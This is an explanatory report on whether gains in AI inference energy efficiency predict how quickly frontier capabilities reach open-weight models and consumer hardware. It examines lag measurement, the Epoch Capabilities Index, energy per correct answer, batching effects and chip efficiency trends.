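# Inference Energy Efficiency as a Predictor of How Frontier AI Capabilities Spread

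## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Inference energy efficiency is the amount of useful work an artificial intelligence (AI) model does per unit of electricity when answering requests. It has improved every year as chips have got better and developers have learned to get the same performance from smaller models, and the price of using AI has fallen with it. Over the same period, abilities that first appeared in a few expensive models have appeared some months later in models that anyone can download, and later still in models that run on ordinary computers. This spread matters for safety because a model that can help break into computer networks poses a different problem once it runs on a laptop than it did when only three companies controlled it.

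The claim is that improvements in inference energy efficiency predict how frontier AI capabilities spread. If the energy and cost of using a capability fall at a known rate, we can calculate when it will be within reach of a given budget or machine, and so forecast when it will be widely available. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) states a version of this claim explicitly for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. It argues that the model size needed for a fixed level of performance keeps shrinking, while the computation a chip of a fixed price can do keeps growing. These two trends multiply, so what a chip of that price can run must improve faster than either trend alone.

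The arithmetic is short. Suppose a task costs c today, the cost falls by a factor of g every year, and some group can afford b per task. The ability comes within that group's budget after t years, where

t = log(c / b) / log(g)

As a hypothetical example, if a task costs 50 dollars, its cost falls tenfold each year and the group's budget is 50 cents, the group can afford the task in two years. The formula is uncontroversial, but one can dispute whether g holds steady and whether money is what keeps the group from having the ability. If the only model with the ability belongs to a company that sells access to approved customers, no fall in cost will put that model on anyone else's computer.

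### How a model runs, and what makes it cheaper

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a person asking for a travel plan and the model using what it learned about geography and transport to write an itinerary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *AI energy use* that a single chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, which is under three watt-hours for a 1,000-watt oven.

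Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A model might treat "cat" as one token but split "uncatlike" into "un", "cat" and "like". Providers bill by the token, and the model does a new round of computation for every token it writes. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can use far more energy on the same question than a model that answers at once, even if both use the same energy per token.

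A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its servers, and outsiders send text in and get text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term fairly strictly. The developer must provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A developer can meet that standard and still keep the training data secret.

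Many recent models use only a small part of their network for each token, so their size is described by two counts. Total parameters are all the numbers the model stores, and active parameters are the ones it uses for any one token. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, about one in 27. Most of the network consists of 896 blocks, or "experts", and a routing step picks 16 of them for each token.

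The number of active parameters largely determines the computation per token, and therefore much of the energy. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the machine needs, since any expert may be needed next. This trade-off also applies to small models. *Dense2MoE* (2026), a study of models for small devices, describes one that activates 0.42 billion parameters per token for speed, but all of its about 1.66 billion parameters must fit in the device's memory. This complicates the claim, because a developer who splits a model into more experts can cut the energy per token without making the model any easier to fit on a home computer.

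Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter with fewer bits, much as one might round 0.7312 to 0.7. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so some precision is lost, but the four-bit model takes a quarter of the space and the chip moves a quarter of the data. Kimi K3's weights come in a four-bit format, and Moonshot trained the model with that rounding in place so that it would lose less accuracy. Its 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, compared with 5.6 terabytes at sixteen.

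Distillation transfers abilities from a stronger "teacher" model to a "student" model, which a developer trains to imitate the teacher's outputs, for instance worked solutions to mathematics problems. The *International AI Safety Report* cites work that used as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot directly raise the best performance, because it needs a teacher, but it can speed up the spread of existing abilities. It also works on closed models, because the student needs only the teacher's answers and not its weights.

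### Four things that "diffusion" can mean

Diffusion is the spread of an ability from the first model that has it to other models, machines and users. People use the word for at least four different events, so it is easy to mistake a forecast of one for a forecast of another.

An AI capability can spread in four ways. First, it may become cheap to use through a provider, which can monitor a user's traffic and close the account. Second, a model with the capability may become available as downloadable weights, which the developer can't take back. Third, the capability may become available on a device a person already owns, without anyone else's server. This is a separate step because people can download models that they can't run. Fourth, another actor may become able to train an equivalent model from scratch. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) deals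 with the fourth. In its model, a large investor is the first to train a system with some "Capability X". As the computation needed for that level of performance falls, an actor with a moderate budget can train one too, which the paper calls the access effect.

A model can be available through its provider before its weights can be downloaded. For Kimi K3, the gap was eleven days. Moonshot opened the model to users through its apps and its API (the interface through which other programs call a model) on 16 July 2026, and in the launch post on its Kimi site it promised the weights by 27 July. It met that date, according to Chang (2026), *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

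Kimi K3 itself will probably never run on a home computer. A high-end consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than forty of them, and the only compatible machine listed on the model's Hugging Face page is a data-centre server. If its abilities reach home computers, it will be through a smaller model that matches its scores.

In *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported Moonshot's statement that it was publishing its training methods and three pieces of its training software together with the weights. These releases provide much of the know-how needed to train an equivalent model, but not the chips or the data. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. For most actors, no date can be given for training an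 equivalent.

These dates are for a model, and the ability may be older. The card lists the same score, 93.5%, for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5, a closed model, since 23 April, so anyone willing to use a provider could get that level of performance three months before the Kimi K3 weights came out.

### What a leading indicator has to do

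Two things can both change steadily for years without either helping to predict the other. Efficiency has to meet three conditions to count as a leading indicator of diffusion.

A predictor must change before the thing it predicts. Building permits help economists predict next year's supply of houses because builders need a permit before they build. The order is less obvious with AI. If the price of a capability drops because a dozen companies are competing to host a newly released open-weight model, the capability spread before its price dropped. Energy measurements have a similar problem because outsiders can measure the power use only of models they can run, and most of those models already have public weights.

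The predictor's relation to the outcome must also be stable. A rule such as "when energy per answer has fallen by this much, the ability reaches consumer hardware" has to hold for the next generation of models, not only for the models it was derived from. The split between total and active parameters could break such a rule, because energy per token can keep falling while the memory requirement stays the same or grows.

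A forecast based on efficiency must also beat a simple baseline. The natural one is persistence, which assumes that the last measured lag will repeat. If open-weight models took five months to match the last closed leader, persistence predicts five months for the next, without using any energy data. The efficiency forecast must be more accurate than this over many cases, using only information available at the time of the forecast. People skip this condition most often, but it determines whether efficiency predicts the spread of capabilities or only changes alongside it.

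### Reading a lag off a chart

The outcome to be forecast is a lag, which can be measured in more than one way. The usual starting point is the frontier, the best performance of any released model at a given date. Companies also have stronger unreleased models (the internal frontier), which no public chart includes. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The consumer-hardware lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and a model that runs on one consumer device matching it.

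On a chart of scores against dates, one line shows the best closed model to date and another shows the best open-weight model to date. The horizontal gap is the length of time between the two lines at the score of a new open-weight model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines it as D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. The vertical gap is the number of points by which the closed line is above the open-weight line on a single date.

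The same page gives an example of both gaps, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, so the horizontal gap was 3.4 months. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the vertical gap was nine points.

Neither gap can substitute for the other. If the frontier rises by three points a month and open-weight models trail by five months, they are 15 points behind. If the frontier then speeds up to four points a month and the lag stays at five months, the difference grows to 20 points. Measured in points, open models would appear to be falling further behind, even though the lag in months had not changed. The horizontal gap, in months, is the relevant one for studying when an ability spreads.

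Lags can be grouped by the closed model's release date or the open model's, and the choice affects the results. *How far behind are open models?* measures a lag from when a closed model first crosses a score threshold to when an open model crosses it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. That lag can be dated to January, as the age of the gap R1 had just closed, or to September, as the time o1-preview's lead would last. Forecasters want lags dated the second way, but those for today's leading models are still unknown because open models haven't yet crossed the same thresholds. Counting only completed lags would make recent ones look too short, since a score that a closed model first reached two months ago can't have a completed lag longer than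 two months. The study avoids this problem by dating every lag to the open model's release.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A chart like this needs a score that stays informative for years, but single benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) don't stay informative that long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that bad and terrible models both score near 0%, good and superb models both score near 100%, and models pass through the useful middle range quickly. Their method, which resembles chess ratings, uses whatever results exist to jointly estimate one capability score for each model and one difficulty score for each benchmark. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

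The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the public version of this method, and Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks in it as 41. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models near its own level. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Take two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and about 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

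The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, GPT-5 set at 150, and no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, so old scores change. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in Epoch's October 2025 table and 147.3 in its May 2026 table, so it is unwise to measure a lag by taking one model's score from an old table and the other's from a new one.

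Every score except the two anchors has a margin of error, which can change the measured lag. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, has an ECI of 151.6, with a 90% interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from the previous November, has 153.5. By these point estimates, Kimi K2.6 had not matched a model five months older. Epoch uses a more lenient rule. It resamples the benchmark results many times and treats the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Because the two models' intervals overlap so much, Kimi K2.6 may well pass this test, which would shorten its lag. Either rule is defensible, but a forecast has to be scored by the same one throughout.

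A single score for general capability can also mislead, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field. Someone worried about a particular ability, such as hacking, needs the lag for that ability, which the general index doesn't measure. Epoch computes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results from another for cyber capabilities.

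## How the energy cost of a correct answer is measured

To forecast when someone will be able to afford a capability, we need the rate g at which its cost falls. We can estimate that rate from energy data only if researchers measure the energy a model uses per problem solved in the same way at different dates. Most published figures are for something slightly different, such as energy per token, energy per prompt or accuracy per watt, and the differences are big enough to move a forecast by years.

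### Energy per token, tokens per attempt and success rate

Energy per correct answer is the total energy a model spends on a set of tasks divided by the number it solves. If a model spends e joules per token, writes n tokens per attempt and solves a fraction p of the tasks, then

energy per correct answer = e × n / p

A joule is the energy of one watt for one second, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour. Dividing the average energy per attempt by p, the fraction of tasks solved, includes the energy of failed attempts in the energy per correct answer. A model that solves half its tasks therefore uses, on average over the whole set, the energy of two attempts per correct answer. Retrying a failed problem may not help, since a model can fail on the same problem every time.

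Two hypothetical models attempt a set of mathematics problems. Model A is small and uses 0.5 joules per token, but it reasons at length, writing 12,000 tokens per problem. It solves 80% of the problems, so it uses 0.5 × 12,000 / 0.8 = 7,500 joules, or about 2.1 watt-hours, per correct answer. Model B uses 2 joules per token, writes 1,000 tokens per problem and solves 70%, so it uses 2 × 1,000 / 0.7 ≈ 2,900 joules, or about 0.8 watt-hours, per correct answer. Model A uses a quarter as much energy per token as Model B but 2.6 times as much per correct answer.

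Real models show the same pattern. In *Leveraging Mathematical Reasoning of LLMs for Efficient GPU Thread Mapping* (2026), language models had to derive equations for dividing work among the threads of a graphics chip. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, often did no better per joule than models three times its size. Llama 3.3, which is about the same size as that version of R1, wrote its code quickly and did better per joule.

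*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports energy use, output length and scores for 86 open-weight models on seven benchmarks, using machines ranging from a desktop graphics card to a server with eight data-centre chips. Even with the extremes excluded, tokens per attempt varied by a factor of 6 to 14 on a given machine, and energy per token by a factor of 3 to 10. The two were almost uncorrelated, so neither can be used as a proxy for the other. For example, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated nearly the same number of tokens on the same card, but their energy use differed 23-fold.

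The combined effect is large even among models of similar ability. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, 29 of the setups that Yang and Armour tested scored at least 80%. The most efficient of these used 1.5 watt-hours per correct answer and the least efficient used 50, though some of that gap comes from the machines and not the models. Even 50 watt-hours costs only one cent at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the hardware costs far more than the electricity it uses in a year. Energy use is still a guide to cost, because a model that uses more energy usually keeps an expensive chip busy for longer.

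Reasoning affects all three factors. Many recent models let the user switch reasoning on or off, so Yang and Armour could compare the two settings in 44 pairs with the same weights and hardware. Switching reasoning on multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points, though the score fell in eight pairs. Part of the extra energy comes from the length of the output. A model stores information about everything it has written so far, which leaves memory for fewer simultaneous requests. Tokens near the end of very long outputs took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as tokens near the beginning.

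On hard problems, longer reasoning can reduce the energy used per correct answer. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates the energy that a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, uses on AIME problems at different reasoning lengths. At about 2,000 tokens, the model solves 3% of the problems and uses 89 joules per attempt, or roughly 3,000 joules per correct answer. At about 4,000 tokens, it solves 14% and uses 299 joules per attempt, or roughly 2,100 joules per correct answer. On easier questions, the most efficient length can be much shorter. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model got the most correct answers per joule on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when its reasoning was capped at 256 tokens.

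A limit on output length can determine which model looks efficient. Yang and Armour capped output at about 32,000 tokens on most of the harder benchmarks and marked answers wrong if the cap cut them off. On the 2026 AIME problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of four models under that cap and first under the highest cap they tested. Readers need to know the benchmark, the machine and the cap to interpret a figure for energy per correct answer.

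### Intelligence per watt and accuracy per joule

The best-known attempt to put ability and efficiency into one number is intelligence per watt (IPW). Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, proposed it as a way to track how well models run on personal machines. They work at Stanford University and Together AI, a company that sells AI computing. Their two main measures are

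IPW = average accuracy / average power draw

accuracy per joule = average accuracy / average energy per query

Energy is power multiplied by time, so accuracy per joule accounts for how long the machine works on each query, while IPW does not. Accuracy per joule is also the reciprocal of energy per correct answer.

IPW and energy per correct answer can change differently when a chip gets faster. Suppose a machine draws 100 watts, takes ten seconds per query and answers half its queries correctly. Its IPW, which is accuracy divided by power, is 0.005, and it uses 2,000 joules per correct answer. A new chip that draws the same power but takes five seconds halves the energy per correct answer and leaves IPW unchanged. If the new chip instead draws 200 watts and takes two and a half seconds, energy per correct answer still halves, but IPW worsens to 0.0025.

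Saad-Falcon and colleagues present IPW as the successor to performance per watt, which doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2009 as computing moved from mainframes to personal computers. "Performance" in that older measure means computations per second, so performance per watt is computations per joule. The closer equivalent for AI is accuracy per joule. IPW instead helps show what a device can do when its battery or cooling limits its power draw.

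### The Stanford and Together AI study

Saad-Falcon and colleagues assembled about a million single-turn queries, meaning one question and one answer. Half a million were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, from the WildChat collection. Another half a million were reasoning problems, mostly in science and mathematics, and about 38,500 came from two harder multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

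They ran these queries on more than 20 "local" models, which they defined as models with at most 20 billion active parameters. Most came from the Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families, and two older models were included for comparison over time. The local hardware was two Nvidia workstation cards and an Apple desktop computer with the M4 Max chip. They also ran the models on data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD and SambaNova.

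For multiple-choice questions, accuracy meant picking the right option. For reasoning problems, a language model compared each response with a reference answer. Chat prompts have no correct answer, so a language model judged each response against one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as success. The study's descriptions of this step conflict. One appendix names GPT-4o as the judge and another names Qwen3-235B, which would then have been comparing other models' responses with its own. *Intelligence Per Watt*, a web summary of the study by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison models. The difference matters because tying with Qwen3-235B is easier than tying with the best closed models.

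The researchers measured power by reading the chips' built-in sensors every 50 milliseconds through the manufacturers' software, and they averaged ten runs of each query. They estimate the error of such readings at 10 to 15%. Each machine handled one query at a time, except where noted below.

For the trend, they paired what they considered the best local model of each year with the best local hardware. The last column of the table gives power, calculated as accuracy divided by IPW.

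| Year | Model and hardware | Queries handled | IPW | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

IPW rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. The model factor is the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%, and the hardware factor matches the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts. IPW doesn't account for speed, so the hardware factor would have been the same if the newer machine had been ten times slower. The hardware gain also looks larger because the card used for 2023 was already old. Nvidia's datasheet for it dates from March 2019, while the one for the card used for 2024 dates from February 2023.

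Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, with models contributing a factor of 3.1 and hardware a factor of 5.9. Hardware counts for more in this measure than in IPW because newer chips also finish sooner. The paper presents the 18-fold figure alongside the two-year gain in IPW, but the chart's caption dates it to 16 months, and an appendix describes a per-joule comparison on Nvidia data-centre chips from April 2024 to August 2025. Over 16 months, an 18-fold gain is 8.7-fold a year, a rate that would cut the energy per correct answer a hundredfold in 2.1 years. Over 24 months, it is 4.2-fold a year, and the same cut would take 3.2 years. Someone who mistook the IPW trend of 2.3-fold a year for the fall in energy per correct answer would get 5.5 years.

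The study's most quoted number is 88.7%, the share of queries that at least one of the 20-odd local models handled correctly. To achieve that in practice, you would have to know in advance which model to ask. The best single model handled about 71%. Local models handled over 93% of creative and humanities queries, but only about 60% of those in architecture and engineering.

When the same model ran on both, the data-centre chips' IPW was at least 1.4 times the Mac's. Per joule, Nvidia's B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times better than the Mac, and SambaNova's chip was 6.5 to 7.4 times better. The per-watt gap again reflects differences in power draw. With Qwen3-32B, the published figures imply about 253 watts for the B200 and 353 for the Mac. The Mac's figure is twice that implied for the same machine running gpt-oss-120b. Because the hardware trend depends this much on the choice of model, it is weak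 evidence about hardware.

Yang and Armour also looked for a trend in energy per benchmark point and didn't find one. They compared models released between July 2024 and August 2026, keeping the hardware fixed. Energy per point rose by an estimated 7 to 77% a year, depending on the machine, but the estimates are so uncertain that the data are also consistent with no change. Newer models scored higher, but the reasoning models among them also used more energy. Yang and Armour had few models from before mid-2025, so this is weak evidence against a trend.

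The best models improved on the oldest ones by factors of 5 to 32, depending on the machine. The best model matters more than the average for how a capability spreads, because one efficient model is enough to make the capability available at low energy. But the best results all date from between April 2025 and April 2026, and no model released in the following four months beat them.

### Where the measurements change with the set-up

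Running one query at a time is realistic for a laptop but very unrealistic for a data centre. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write a token, and one reading can serve many requests if the operator batches them. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran 64 queries at a time on the B200, energy per query for Qwen3-8B fell from 6,449 joules to 548, and accuracy per joule rose 11- to 20-fold across the three models they tried. Yang and Armour found a similar effect on a server with eight H100 chips, where single requests used on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as full batches.

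So the 1.4-fold gap greatly understates the advantage of data centres. For Qwen3-8B, a correct answer takes about 2.3 times as much energy on the Mac as on a B200 handling one query at a time, and about 28 times as much as on a B200 handling 64 at once. In this test, batching raises the B200's power draw from 255 to 883 watts and leaves accuracy unchanged, so IPW calculated from the whole chip's power falls by a factor of 3.5 even though each answer takes much less energy.

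The result also depends on which components the power reading covers. Yang and Armour compared Nvidia's GB10, a small desktop machine, with the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. The GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the card when they counted only its graphics processor, but 1.03 times as much when they included the rest of the chip package, mainly memory. The second comparison is fairer because the card's reading includes its memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured only the graphics part of the Mac's chip, so their figures may overstate the Mac's efficiency.

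Single questions are also the easiest kind of work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested agents, which are models that take many steps and use tools, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 80 command-line tasks. The best local result was 14.2% on the first set and 37.5% on the second, far below the 71% on single questions. They call the test a sanity check, and 245 tasks is a small sample, but long tasks like these are closer to the dangerous abilities people worry about, such as hacking.

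In the agent test, the two metrics also rank the same machines in opposite orders. The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 solved 39.7% of the command-line tasks on a server with eight H100 chips and 37.5% on the Mac. The Mac was 3.7 times better by IPW because it draws a quarter of the power. But it took eleven times as long and used about 17,500 joules per correct answer, compared with 5,800 for the server. This result contradicts the paper's statement that rankings hold across its metrics.

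A weak model on a small chip can have a very high IPW. On an iPhone 16 Pro, the small model Granite-4.0-h-tiny got 28.5% of the questions right while drawing 8.5 watts. Its published IPW is six times that of Qwen3-4B on the Mac, which got 44.5% right. The true ratio may be larger, since dividing the phone's reported accuracy by its reported power gives three times the IPW in the table. Using accuracy per joule instead only partly corrects this advantage for weak models. The phone still uses less energy per correct answer than the Mac, because it answers the easy questions with little energy and the metric counts all correct answers equally.

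For this reason, Yang and Armour keep score and energy separate. They call a setup efficient if no other setup scores at least as high for the same energy or less. Only 21 of the 82 setups in their main comparison met this standard. In an extreme case of inefficiency, Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning switched on scored 77.6 and used a geometric mean of 1,307 watt-hours per pass through a benchmark, across the seven benchmarks, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours. This method suits the study of how capabilities spread better than a ratio does, because researchers can fix a score that represents the ability in question and record the lowest energy at which any model reaches it on each date.

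### Closed models

Such a record must start with the energy the frontier model used when it first reached the score. Outsiders can count a closed model's tokens and grade its answers, but they depend on company disclosures for the energy it used.

Google has published the most detailed figures. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, the host computers' processors and memory 0.06, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. Counting only the AI chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The analysis leaves out prompts that generate images or video (Axios, *Google shares how much energy is used for new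 Gemini AI prompts*, 2025).

The same paper reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, with a factor of 23 from changes to the models and 1.4 from keeping machines busier. If this rate were used as g, energy would fall a hundredfold in 16 months. But the rate doesn't measure a fall at fixed performance, because the median also depends on which models people use. Google works out the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average of the model that handles the middle prompt. If a small model handles 60% of prompts at 0.1 watt-hours each and a large one handles 40% at 5, the median is 0.1 and the mean is about 2.1. Moving a few per cent of users from the large model to the small one can lower the median 50-fold without making either model more efficient.

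Google's figure covers e × n in the formula above for a typical prompt. It doesn't include p, and it comes without a benchmark score or token count. It shows how much electricity ordinary chatbot use takes, but not how much a difficult problem takes on Google's best model.

OpenAI has disclosed less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues point out that Altman didn't explain what the number covers or how OpenAI arrived at it, so no one can compare it with other figures. In late October 2026, a newsletter article by Adolf (2026), *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, still relied on both numbers, along with Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours for GPT-4o. Since those figures were published, companies have released several generations of models that reason for longer. Saporiti (2026),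 in *Energia, quanto consuma l'intelligenza artificiale?*, observed the same month that companies presenting new models concentrate on performance and put energy use second.

Outside researchers have tried to fill the gap with estimates. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* (current version September 2026) infers a closed model's energy per token from measurements of open-weight models, run on known hardware, that most resemble it in observed performance. The dashboard assumes that every model writes the same number of tokens, so its comparison leaves out how long each model reasons.

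These estimates may be good enough for a company's carbon accounts, but they can't be used to test whether efficiency predicts diffusion. That test requires measuring how much the energy needed for a capability fell between its first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. If the closed model's figure is estimated from similar open models, the calculated drop depends largely on how similar the models were assumed to be.

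Companies could solve this problem by submitting their closed models to the AI Energy Score, a public rating scheme. According to Sustainable Brands' *New AI Energy Score Helps Users Rein in Its Negative Impacts*, a developer can have a closed model tested in a secured environment. But taking part is voluntary, and the scheme runs one query at a time, which is not how companies serve their models.

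Even among open-weight models, the strongest are often too large for independent researchers to measure. Yang and Armour stopped at 400 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power to test larger models, and Kimi K3 has seven times as many. Direct measurements therefore cover mainly the models that have already spread, and researchers have to estimate the energy use from earlier in each ability's history using chip specifications, model sizes and prices.

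## Chips and serving software

When energy measurements are missing, we can use chip specifications to estimate energy use only if we know how a chip uses energy to generate a token. Most of that energy is used to move the model's parameters, but the share depends heavily on how many people the chip is serving at once.

### Where the energy of a token goes

To write a token, a chip multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by the model's parameters and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per active parameter. The chip must also fetch each of those parameters from memory. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao et al., 2026) lists the energy of both steps for Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. One 16-bit operation takes 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and fetching one byte takes about 105. A 16-bit parameter is two bytes long, so fetching it takes about 210 picojoules,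 150 times the 1.4 picojoules that its two operations take.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, that comes to about 1.7 joules per token for fetching and 0.01 for arithmetic. The real ratio is less extreme because the chip's arithmetic units work on blocks of fixed size. With only a few users, the chip fills most of each block with zeros and multiplies those too. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 running a model of this size did up to 64 times as many operations as necessary, and that this padding accounted for up to a fifth of the energy used above idle.

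Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, also limits speed. An A100 can read about 2 terabytes per second, so it can read 16 gigabytes of parameters about 125 times a second. If each reading produces one token, a single user can't get more than about 125 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

The limit shows up in power readings. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference*, an H200 rated at 700 watts drew only 137 to 290 watts while generating tokens, and its arithmetic cores spent over 88% of the time waiting for data. Slowing the cores cut energy use by up to 32% and reduced speed by less than 1%.

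In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model for one user on two RTX PRO 6000 cards and got about 48 tokens a second. At two bytes per parameter, the cards had to read 54 gigabytes for each token, or 2.6 terabytes per second in total. Lowering each card's power limit from 600 to 400 watts didn't change the speed. At 300 watts, well below the 420 that each card had been drawing, the speed fell to a third. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would therefore be hardly any faster for someone running a model at home.

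### Sharing the cost among users

Batching spreads the cost of each fetch over many users' tokens. With the A100 figures and a batch of B users, the energy per parameter for each token is

210 / B + 1.4 picojoules

Serving one user takes 211 picojoules, while serving 16 users together takes 14.5 picojoules each. At 150 users, fetching and arithmetic use the same amount of energy, and larger batches save little more. The formula leaves out idle power, which batching also spreads across users, and the stored record of each user's conversation, which users can't share.

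Luo and colleagues measured the effect of batching on a whole server, including its processors, fans and power supplies. The server used 29.8 joules per token when it handled one mathematics problem at a time, and 0.92, or 32 times less, when 16 chat requests arrived every second. It drew about the same power in both cases. Batching probably can't account for the whole difference, because the server was running only about 20 requests in parallel. The change from mathematics problems to chat must also have played a part.

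The server used even more energy per token, 58 joules, when the same model worked alone as an agent on software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The model had to reread a growing record of its earlier steps, and the graphics cards were nearly idle while the agent ran tests. One task took about 0.83 kilowatt-hours. A data centre that runs many agents can batch them and use that idle time, but a person running one agent at home can't. This widens the data centre's advantage on long tasks.

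Batching saves less energy with long prompts. The chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so even a single long prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, and adding more requests saves little. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* splits the energy of a request into a fixed part, mostly for reading the prompt, and a part that grows with each token written. For a 1-billion-parameter model on an H200, with 16 requests at a time and prompts of about 4,000 tokens, its measurements imply roughly 68 joules of fixed energy per request and 0.6 joules for each token of the answer. Reading the prompt therefore took as much energy as writing about 115 tokens. For ten-token answers, running 16 requests together cut the energy per token 6.3-fold with 512-token prompts, but only 1.2-fold with prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

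Large batches also need memory. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who run the independent energy-measurement project ML.ENERGY, tested 46 AI models in 1,858 set-ups on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one H100 had room for only 64 requests at a time. Two H100s had room for 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%, even though twice as many chips were running. Across all the tests, larger batches typically cut energy per token by a factor of three to five.

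Larger batches make each user wait longer for every token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany an independent benchmark of AI chips, therefore plot a system's total output against the speed each user gets. A tokens-per-joule figure means little without that speed, because an operator can improve the figure by serving each user more slowly.

### How fast chips improve

The usual figure for growth in chip energy efficiency comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, efficiency doubles about every two years. The comparison uses leading chips' peak 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 reaches up to 1.4 trillion, and Meta's MTIA, the best chip in the comparison, reaches 2.1 trillion. The figure dates from October 2024, before Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, were in wide use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*,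 updated in November 2026, lists no newer rate for energy efficiency.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%). It calculates this by adding up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The data end in late 2025 and cover only the chips, not the servers around them.

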